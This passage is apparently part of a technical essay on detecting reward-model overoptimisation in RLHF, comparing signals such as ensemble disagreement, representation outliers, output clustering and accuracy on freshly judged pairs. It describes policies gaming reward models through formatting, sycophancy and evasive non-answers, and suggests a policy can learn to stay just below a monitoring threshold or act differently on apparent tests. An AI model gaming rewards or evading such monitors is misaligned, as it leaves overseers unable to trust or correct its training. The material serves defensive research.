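Developers can also train several reward models on the same comparisons and measure how much their scores for a new response differ. A model's scores for a prompt can all be shifted by an arbitrary constant, so two models that rank every response the same way could appear to disagree unless their scores share a zero point. Eisenstein and colleagues keep the scores centred on zero by adding a small training penalty on the square of the summed scores of the two responses in each comparison.

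Coste and colleagues were the first to use such an ensemble against overoptimisation in language models. They trained five reward models that differed only in their random seeds, and gave each response the score

average score − λ × variance of the scores.

Suppose all five models score one response 2, but score another 5, 1, 1, 1 and 2. Both average 2, but the second has a variance of 2.4, so with λ = 0.5 its final score is only 0.8. The policy therefore gets little reward for a response that only one model overrates.

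In the experiments, a gold reward model labelled the comparisons, and the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-n, the variance penalty prevented overoptimisation and raised the final gold score by up to about 75% over a single reward model. With reinforcement learning, preventing overoptimisation also required a KL penalty of 0.01, while a single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which reduced quality. The reward models therefore disagreed with each other on many of the responses that a single reward model scored incorrectly.

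Eisenstein and colleagues, who worked mostly with human preferences, were less optimistic, but their results support treating disagreement between reward models as a warning sign. During reinforcement learning, they regularly sampled five summaries of each post and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell as training continued, most of all under a weak KL penalty and between models from different pretraining runs. Training against an ensemble of models from different pretraining runs also produced better policies than training against an ensemble whose members shared a pretraining run.

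Some faults got past every ensemble because all its members made the same mistakes. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for general quality, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why no analysis of the scores alone can find such mistakes. Split each reward model's error into a part that all J models share and a part of its own, and assume that the parts are independent. Then

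- variance of the average score's error = Var(shared) + Var(own) / J
- expected disagreement = (J − 1)/J × Var(own)

Disagreement among the models in an ensemble doesn't reflect the error they share. If five models have a shared error with variance 1 and individual errors that each have variance 0.1, their disagreement is 0.08 and their average prediction has an error variance of 1.02. If they have no shared error and their individual errors each have variance 1, their disagreement is ten times as high, at 0.8, but their average prediction is more accurate, with an error variance of 0.2.

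Afrin and Shihab also prove that the shared error can't be recovered from the scores. If every model overrates flattery by one point, the scores are the same as they would be if flattery deserved that point, so only outside evidence can separate the two cases. In their tests on existing reward models, averaging four models reduced the error only as much as averaging about 1.5 independent models would.

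A single reward model can also estimate its own uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways to do this, including a method that trains only the final layer and calculates how well the comparisons determine its weights:

uncertainty = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), where H = λI + sum of (z_A − z_B)(z_A − z_B)ᵀ.

Here z is the model's internal representation of a response, the sum covers all compared pairs A and B, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant. The uncertainty is high in directions where the compared responses never differed, so it is close to a measure of feature coverage.

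In the earlier example, every comparison was between a confident correct answer and a hesitant wrong one. With 1,000 comparisons and λ = 1, the uncertainty is 0.03 for a confident correct answer and 0.71 for a confident wrong one. The method would flag the confident wrong answer as new behaviour even if the reward model scored it highly. This works only because the representation in the example encodes correctness and tone separately, which a real model's representation may not do.

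None of the four methods in *RewardUQ* was consistently best. The results depended on the model's size, its training data and, most of all, its starting point. Methods that kept the underlying model fixed did much better when that model was already a good reward model. The study tested the methods on a standard benchmark rather than during policy training, so it doesn't show which would give the earliest warning.

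### Outliers inside the reward model

The reward model's internal representations can show that a response is unusual even when its score looks normal. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) bases a test on InfoRM, a reward model that compresses each response into a small representation. Its training penalizes any information in that representation that doesn't help predict the judges' choices.

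The test starts with responses from the policy before reinforcement learning. It records the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of their representations, then measures how far each new representation s lies from them:

distance = √[(s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)].

The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far a response lies from the average of the original responses, giving more weight to directions in which those responses varied little. If their standard deviation is 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a shift of 0.5 gives a distance of 0.5 in the first and 5 in the second. The test assumes the original responses are normally distributed and flags a new response if fewer than 1% of them should lie that far out. If the policy hasn't changed, about 1% of its responses should be flagged. A much higher share is a warning that feedback may no longer reach the policy's new behaviours.

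During training with an ordinary reward model, the share of flagged responses stayed low at first and then rose sharply. Responses that GPT-4 had identified as exploiting the reward model lay much further out than the rest. Miao and colleagues found this pattern with four language models and 15 datasets, which is broad evidence for this field.

GPT-4 was checking for known faults, though, such as excessive caution, answers that missed the point, and repetition. The results don't show that the test would catch an unfamiliar fault, or one that leaves a response looking ordinary. A good new behaviour could also be an outlier. And the test didn't work on ordinary reward models, where outliers were scattered and didn't reliably match the bad responses, so developers would also have to train an InfoRM model to use it.

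A response can also be unusual for the starting policy and still be covered by the preference data. Miao and colleagues measured distance from the starting policy's responses, but trained the reward model on Anthropic's public comparisons of responses written by other models. To measure coverage, a developer would calculate the mean and covariance from the judged responses instead.

Related methods use the models' hidden representations. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) finds that the policy's own representations differ clearly between normal and overoptimised responses, but its illustration uses only eight of each. In its example, the reward model had accidentally learned to favour apologies. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a hidden representation as many features, only a few of which are active at once.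 A small classifier trained on these features could detect edits that had reversed a reward model's preference, although the difference was almost invisible in the original representation. The classifier needed known examples of such edits to learn from, so it suits faults that developers have already seen.

Distance from the training data and disagreement among reward models can also conflict as signals. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, trained three policies with different values of β and scored them with three reward models. The scores differed most for the policy whose responses were closest to the average of the models' training data. Three policies are too few to establish a pattern, but the result is a reason not to treat closeness to the data as proof that the scores are reliable.

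### New kinds of output

A distance measures only how much the responses have changed. To find out what has changed, developers can run the judged responses and the latest ones through the same text-embedding model, group similar responses, and look for groups whose share has grown. A group that contains 0.1% of the judged responses and 2% of the new ones is worth reading, whatever its average score.

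Ordinary embeddings tend to group responses by subject, so a change in manner may not show up. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) grouped descriptions of the responses instead. They trained small policies against reward models built on Qwen and Llama, and used the average score from two larger reward models as the gold score. They then picked pairs of responses that had nearly equal gold scores but very different scores from the reward model used in training.

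A language model described how the responses in 228 such pairs differed, and clustering the descriptions gave 25 categories. Five appeared mainly in the overrated responses: structured formatting, bulleted key points, closing summaries, lists of outside resources and disclaimers. The method depends on gold scores, so in practice it would need new judgements. But developers wouldn't need new judgements just to describe and cluster the differences between old and new responses.

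Clustering can't find behaviour that the sampled prompts don't bring out. Wang and colleagues' ordinary prompts rarely included unanswerable questions, so they wrote roughly 300 about studies, laws, companies and other things that don't exist. They also asked 300 ordinary factual questions.

| Policy | Invents details about things that don't exist | Leaves ordinary factual questions unanswered |
|---|---|---|
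| Qwen, before reinforcement learning | 83% | 10% |
| Qwen, trained against the Qwen reward model | 97% | 10% |
| Qwen, trained against the Llama reward model | 17% | 67% |
| Llama, before reinforcement learning | 95% | 21% |
| Llama, trained against the Qwen reward model | 100% | 10% |
| Llama, trained against the Llama reward model | 30% | 98% |

The Qwen reward model favoured confident details, and the Llama one favoured appearing diligent, such as by explaining how to look up the answer. Both policies largely stopped answering under the Llama reward model, but a developer who read only the fabrication results would think it had greatly improved them.

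Surface features are the easiest to monitor. Developers can count words, lists, apologies, refusals or emojis in each batch and compare the counts with those in the judged responses. They can also remove a feature from a response, leave the rest unchanged and score it again with the reward model. The change in score shows how much the feature raises the reward, but not whether it raises it too much. In most of Wang and colleagues' runs, closing summaries raised the gold models' scores more than the reward model's.

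Wang and colleagues used such edits to break down the reward gain that the gold models didn't confirm. Formatting accounted for 35% of it when a Qwen policy trained against the Qwen reward model, but for no more than 4% under the Llama reward model. Eight kinds of edit together explained between 6% and 30%, and growth in length was associated with another 14% to 30%. At least half of the unconfirmed gain came from something other than these edits and length. A jump in length or formatting is therefore a good reason to look closer, but the lack of one is poor evidence that nothing has gone wrong.

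### Testing the old reward model on fresh pairs

The most direct check is to sample new pairs of responses from the current policy, have people judge them, and measure how often the old reward model agrees. Developers must do this before retraining the reward model, because a later check would test a different model from the one that has been guiding the policy.

A large fall doesn't take many comparisons to detect. Suppose the reward model's accuracy was p₀ on held-out pairs from its own round, and the developer wants to notice a fall to p₁. If a false alarm may happen 5% of the time and a real fall must be caught 90% of the time, the number of pairs needed is about

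[(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.282 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]².

Detecting a fall in the reward model's accuracy from 72% to 57%, roughly what Meta saw on its October static comparisons, requires 84 pairs. The developer raises the alarm if the model ranks 53 or fewer of them correctly.

| Accuracy falls from 72% to | Fresh pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 57% | 84 |
| 62% | 186 |
| 65% | 372 |
| 67% | 720 |

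The third row is close to the seven-point loss that Razin and colleagues measured when they changed only the generator. The calculation assumes that the pairs come from different prompts and that the developer already knows the 72% precisely.

Accuracy can also fall because the new pairs are harder. Asking judges how strong each preference is helps distinguish this from a problem with the reward model. If accuracy has fallen even on clear preferences, the reward model is probably the cause. Relabelling some old pairs, as described earlier, shows whether the judging has changed.

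### Why the average isn't enough

The size of the sample matters less than where it comes from. Suppose 2% of the fresh pairs involve a new kind of response, and the reward model ranks those pairs correctly only 40% of the time, while its accuracy on the rest is still 72%. Its overall accuracy is

0.98 × 72% + 0.02 × 40% ≈ 71.4%.

Detecting that fall would take a random sample of about 42,000 pairs. If developers already know about the new cluster and sample from it directly, about 25 pairs are enough. A random sample would need around 1,250 pairs to include 25 from the cluster, and the failure would still barely change the average.

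Developers should sample pairs separately from each cluster of responses, with extra pairs from clusters that are new or growing. Each of these pairs should match a response from the cluster with a different kind of response to the same prompt, because comparing two responses that share the new behaviour gives little evidence of whether people like it.

Developers should also collect extra comparison pairs for highly rewarded responses, because training makes these responses more common. They can sample 16 responses to a prompt and have people compare the highest-scoring one with one chosen at random. If people prefer the highest-scoring response less often than the reward model predicts, the reward model overestimates the improvement. If they prefer it less than half the time, training is making the policy worse.

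Wang and colleagues track the same problem over a whole run by calculating

1 − (rise in gold score / rise in the reward model's score),

with both scores on a common scale. The result is 0 if the gold models confirm all of the gain and 1 if they confirm none. In one run it rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600, while the gold score had stopped improving by about step 370. Nothing had collapsed, so a developer waiting for quality to fall would have seen no reason to stop. Wolf and colleagues' mismatch measure also compares the two sets of scores, and likewise needs an independent judge.

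### Random checks and targeted ones

Disagreement between reward models seems a natural way to choose which responses people check. Wang and colleagues compared it with random choice, but in their experiment the checks were part of training. When a response was checked, the gold score replaced the reward model's score, and the policy lost further reward if the two scores were far apart. In the targeted version, a response was checked if the main reward model scored it much higher than a second reward model from another family did.

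Random checks on 5% of responses and targeted checks both raised the policy's win rate by a little under 0.3 percentage points per thousand checks. But the number of targeted checks was harder to plan for. The targeting rule's threshold selected 5% of responses at the start, and this rose to 8.2% because the two reward models disagreed more as the policy changed.

There was also slight evidence that the policy had learned to avoid the rule. Responses were 3.7% more common than expected just below the threshold, though the difference from the random checks was small enough to be chance. If a policy can learn to stay under a threshold, developers who add a warning sign to the reward can no longer rely on it. The same concern applies to Miao and colleagues' outlier test, which they also use as a training penalty. It is safer to keep at least one warning sign, and a random sample of judgements,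 out of training.

Common fixes for a suspicious signal can also make the policy worse. Without any fixes, two AI judges preferred the trained policy to its starting point 66.6% of the time. Penalizing length reduced this to 60.4%, and rewarding the lower score of two reward models reduced it to 61.4%. Coste and colleagues, however, had found that taking the lowest of five scores worked well.

At 5%, the random checks came to about 15,000 over the run, far more than most developers would ask people to do. An AI judge could do them, provided that its mistakes differ from the reward model's. Afrin and Shihab tested two possible judges from different model families. The two judges' scores correlated at 0.42 on school mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so the choice of judge could have reversed the conclusion. Before relying on an AI judge, developers should compare its ratings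 with those of careful people on a sample of the new responses.

### Comparing the signals

| Signal | What it detects | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | Overall movement of the policy | Rare responses, and whether the change is good | Almost none |
| Tail of density ratios | Individual responses the generator hardly ever gave | Faults in familiar responses; unreliable for long ones | Low, if the generator is available |
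| Reward model disagreement | Responses whose scores depend on the random seed or starting model | Errors that all the models share | Several reward models |
| Outliers in representations | Responses unlike earlier ones in ways that matter to judges | Faults that look ordinary | A special reward model |
| New clusters | Kinds of response that have become more common | Behaviours the prompts don't elicit | Low, plus time to read examples |
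| Surface features | Growth in length, formatting, refusals and so on | Changes in content | Almost none |
| Accuracy on random fresh pairs | A large, general loss of accuracy | Failures in small clusters | About 100 to 700 judgements |
| Accuracy by cluster | Failures in particular behaviours | Clusters nobody has identified | About 25 judgements per cluster |

### A worked procedure

The following procedure combines these checks. It is my synthesis of the evidence, not an established standard, and the numbers are illustrative. Suppose a reward model was 72% accurate on held-out pairs from its own round, and the developers save a copy of the policy several times during training.

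1. **Record what is normal.** Before training, the developers sample 5,000 responses from the generator and calculate all the signals that need no judgements. Repeating this with another 5,000 shows how much each signal varies by chance.

2. **Sample the current policy.** At each saved version, they draw 5,000 responses to the same prompts, plus some to recent prompts from users. At one version, KL divergence and length are nearly unchanged, but one cluster has grown from 5 responses to 100. In these, the policy tells the user how to find an answer instead of giving it, and the reward model scores them highly.

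3. **Choose the pairs.** The developers select 90 random pairs, 30 that compare a response from the new cluster with a direct answer, and 60 that compare a top-scoring response with a random one. They add 40 old pairs to check the judges.

4. **Collect judgements before retraining.** The old reward model agrees with the judges on 64 of the 90 random pairs, or 71%, which is no cause for alarm. It agrees on only 12 of the 30 cluster pairs. If its accuracy there were still 72%, a result that low would happen less than once in a thousand tries. The judges prefer the top-scoring response in 39 of the 60 remaining pairs, when the reward model predicted 51.

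5. **Keep the results separate.** Pooling the random and cluster pairs would give an accuracy of 63%, which would wrongly suggest a general failure.

6. **Look for the cause.** The judges agree with the original labels on the old pairs about as often as usual, so the standard of judging hasn't changed. Experts then check some of the cluster pairs and also prefer the direct answers. This points to the reward model and not to the judges.

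7. **Decide.** The developers pause training. The cluster is only 2% of responses, but it is growing and the reward model favours it, so more training would probably make it common. They collect a new round with many pairs from that cluster, retrain the reward model on old and new comparisons together, and test it on fresh pairs they have held back.

The developers could have continued if the judges had agreed with the reward model about the cluster, since the policy would have found something new that people like. If accuracy on the random pairs had fallen to 57 out of 90 or lower, they would have needed a broad new round of preference data. A serious fault, such as dangerous medical advice, would justify a pause after a handful of confirmed cases, without waiting for a statistical test.

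The whole check takes 220 judgements. Anthropic's weekly updates in 2022, by comparison, used an average of about 4,400 new helpfulness comparisons each.

Checking more often produces more false alarms. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, ten checks have a 40% chance of at least one, and checking 20 clusters at once produces one on average. Requiring a second sample to confirm an alarm reduces the chance of a false alarm to 0.25% per check. It also lowers the chance of catching a real fall from 90% to 81%, so for serious faults it is better to accept more false alarms.

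### Can thresholds transfer between systems?

A threshold that works in one system may be meaningless in another, and the evidence mostly supports this objection. KL divergence has a different scale for each training method, and the best measure of uncertainty in *RewardUQ* varied with the model and data. Wang and colleagues' fixed disagreement threshold selected a larger share of responses as the policy changed. Two of Meta's successful versions exceeded the company's limit on win rates.

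Formal guarantees don't yet solve this. Afrin and Shihab derived an upper limit on how much a policy can gain from an ensemble's errors, using a separate sample to estimate those errors. In a test on mathematics problems with 80 sampled pairs, the limit was valid but too loose to be useful. They estimate that a useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs.

Signals that need no judgements are therefore better for deciding where to collect new judgements than for deciding when to halt a project. If a signal is a false alarm, developers only collect a few dozen extra judgements. They can record every signal to learn which ones moved before accuracy fell in their own system, although the pattern may change with the next policy. Accuracy on fresh pairs measures the failure directly, so developers need less of this history to interpret it. How large a fall is acceptable still depends on what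 the model is for.

### When judges can't assess the behaviour

Fresh pairs help only if the people judging them can recognize the better response, and in Wen and colleagues' experiments they often couldn't. A reward model that shared their mistakes would agree with them on fresh pairs, and its measured accuracy could even rise. More judgements of the same kind would make that measurement more precise but wouldn't reveal the shared mistakes.

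Experts with more time can help, as can tools for checking facts or running code. Developers can also ask questions whose answers they already know. For example, Wang and colleagues ask about things that don't exist, so any specific detail in the reply must be invented and nobody has to research it.

Another test used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. Both reward models gave about the same score whether or not the policy accepted the suggestion, while the gold models scored the replies that accepted it much lower. The reward models had failed to detect this fault from the beginning. The policy's tendency to agree hardly changed during training, so no signal based on change would have revealed it.

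Planted questions cover only faults that somebody has thought of, and a policy may behave differently when a question looks like a test. For long research reports or large programs, there may be no known answer to compare with and no expert who can check the whole result in a reasonable time. Developers can still detect that the policy has started to do something new on these tasks, but they can't tell from ordinary preference judgements whether the new behaviour is an improvement. It is safer to limit how much training rewards that behaviour until someone can check it.
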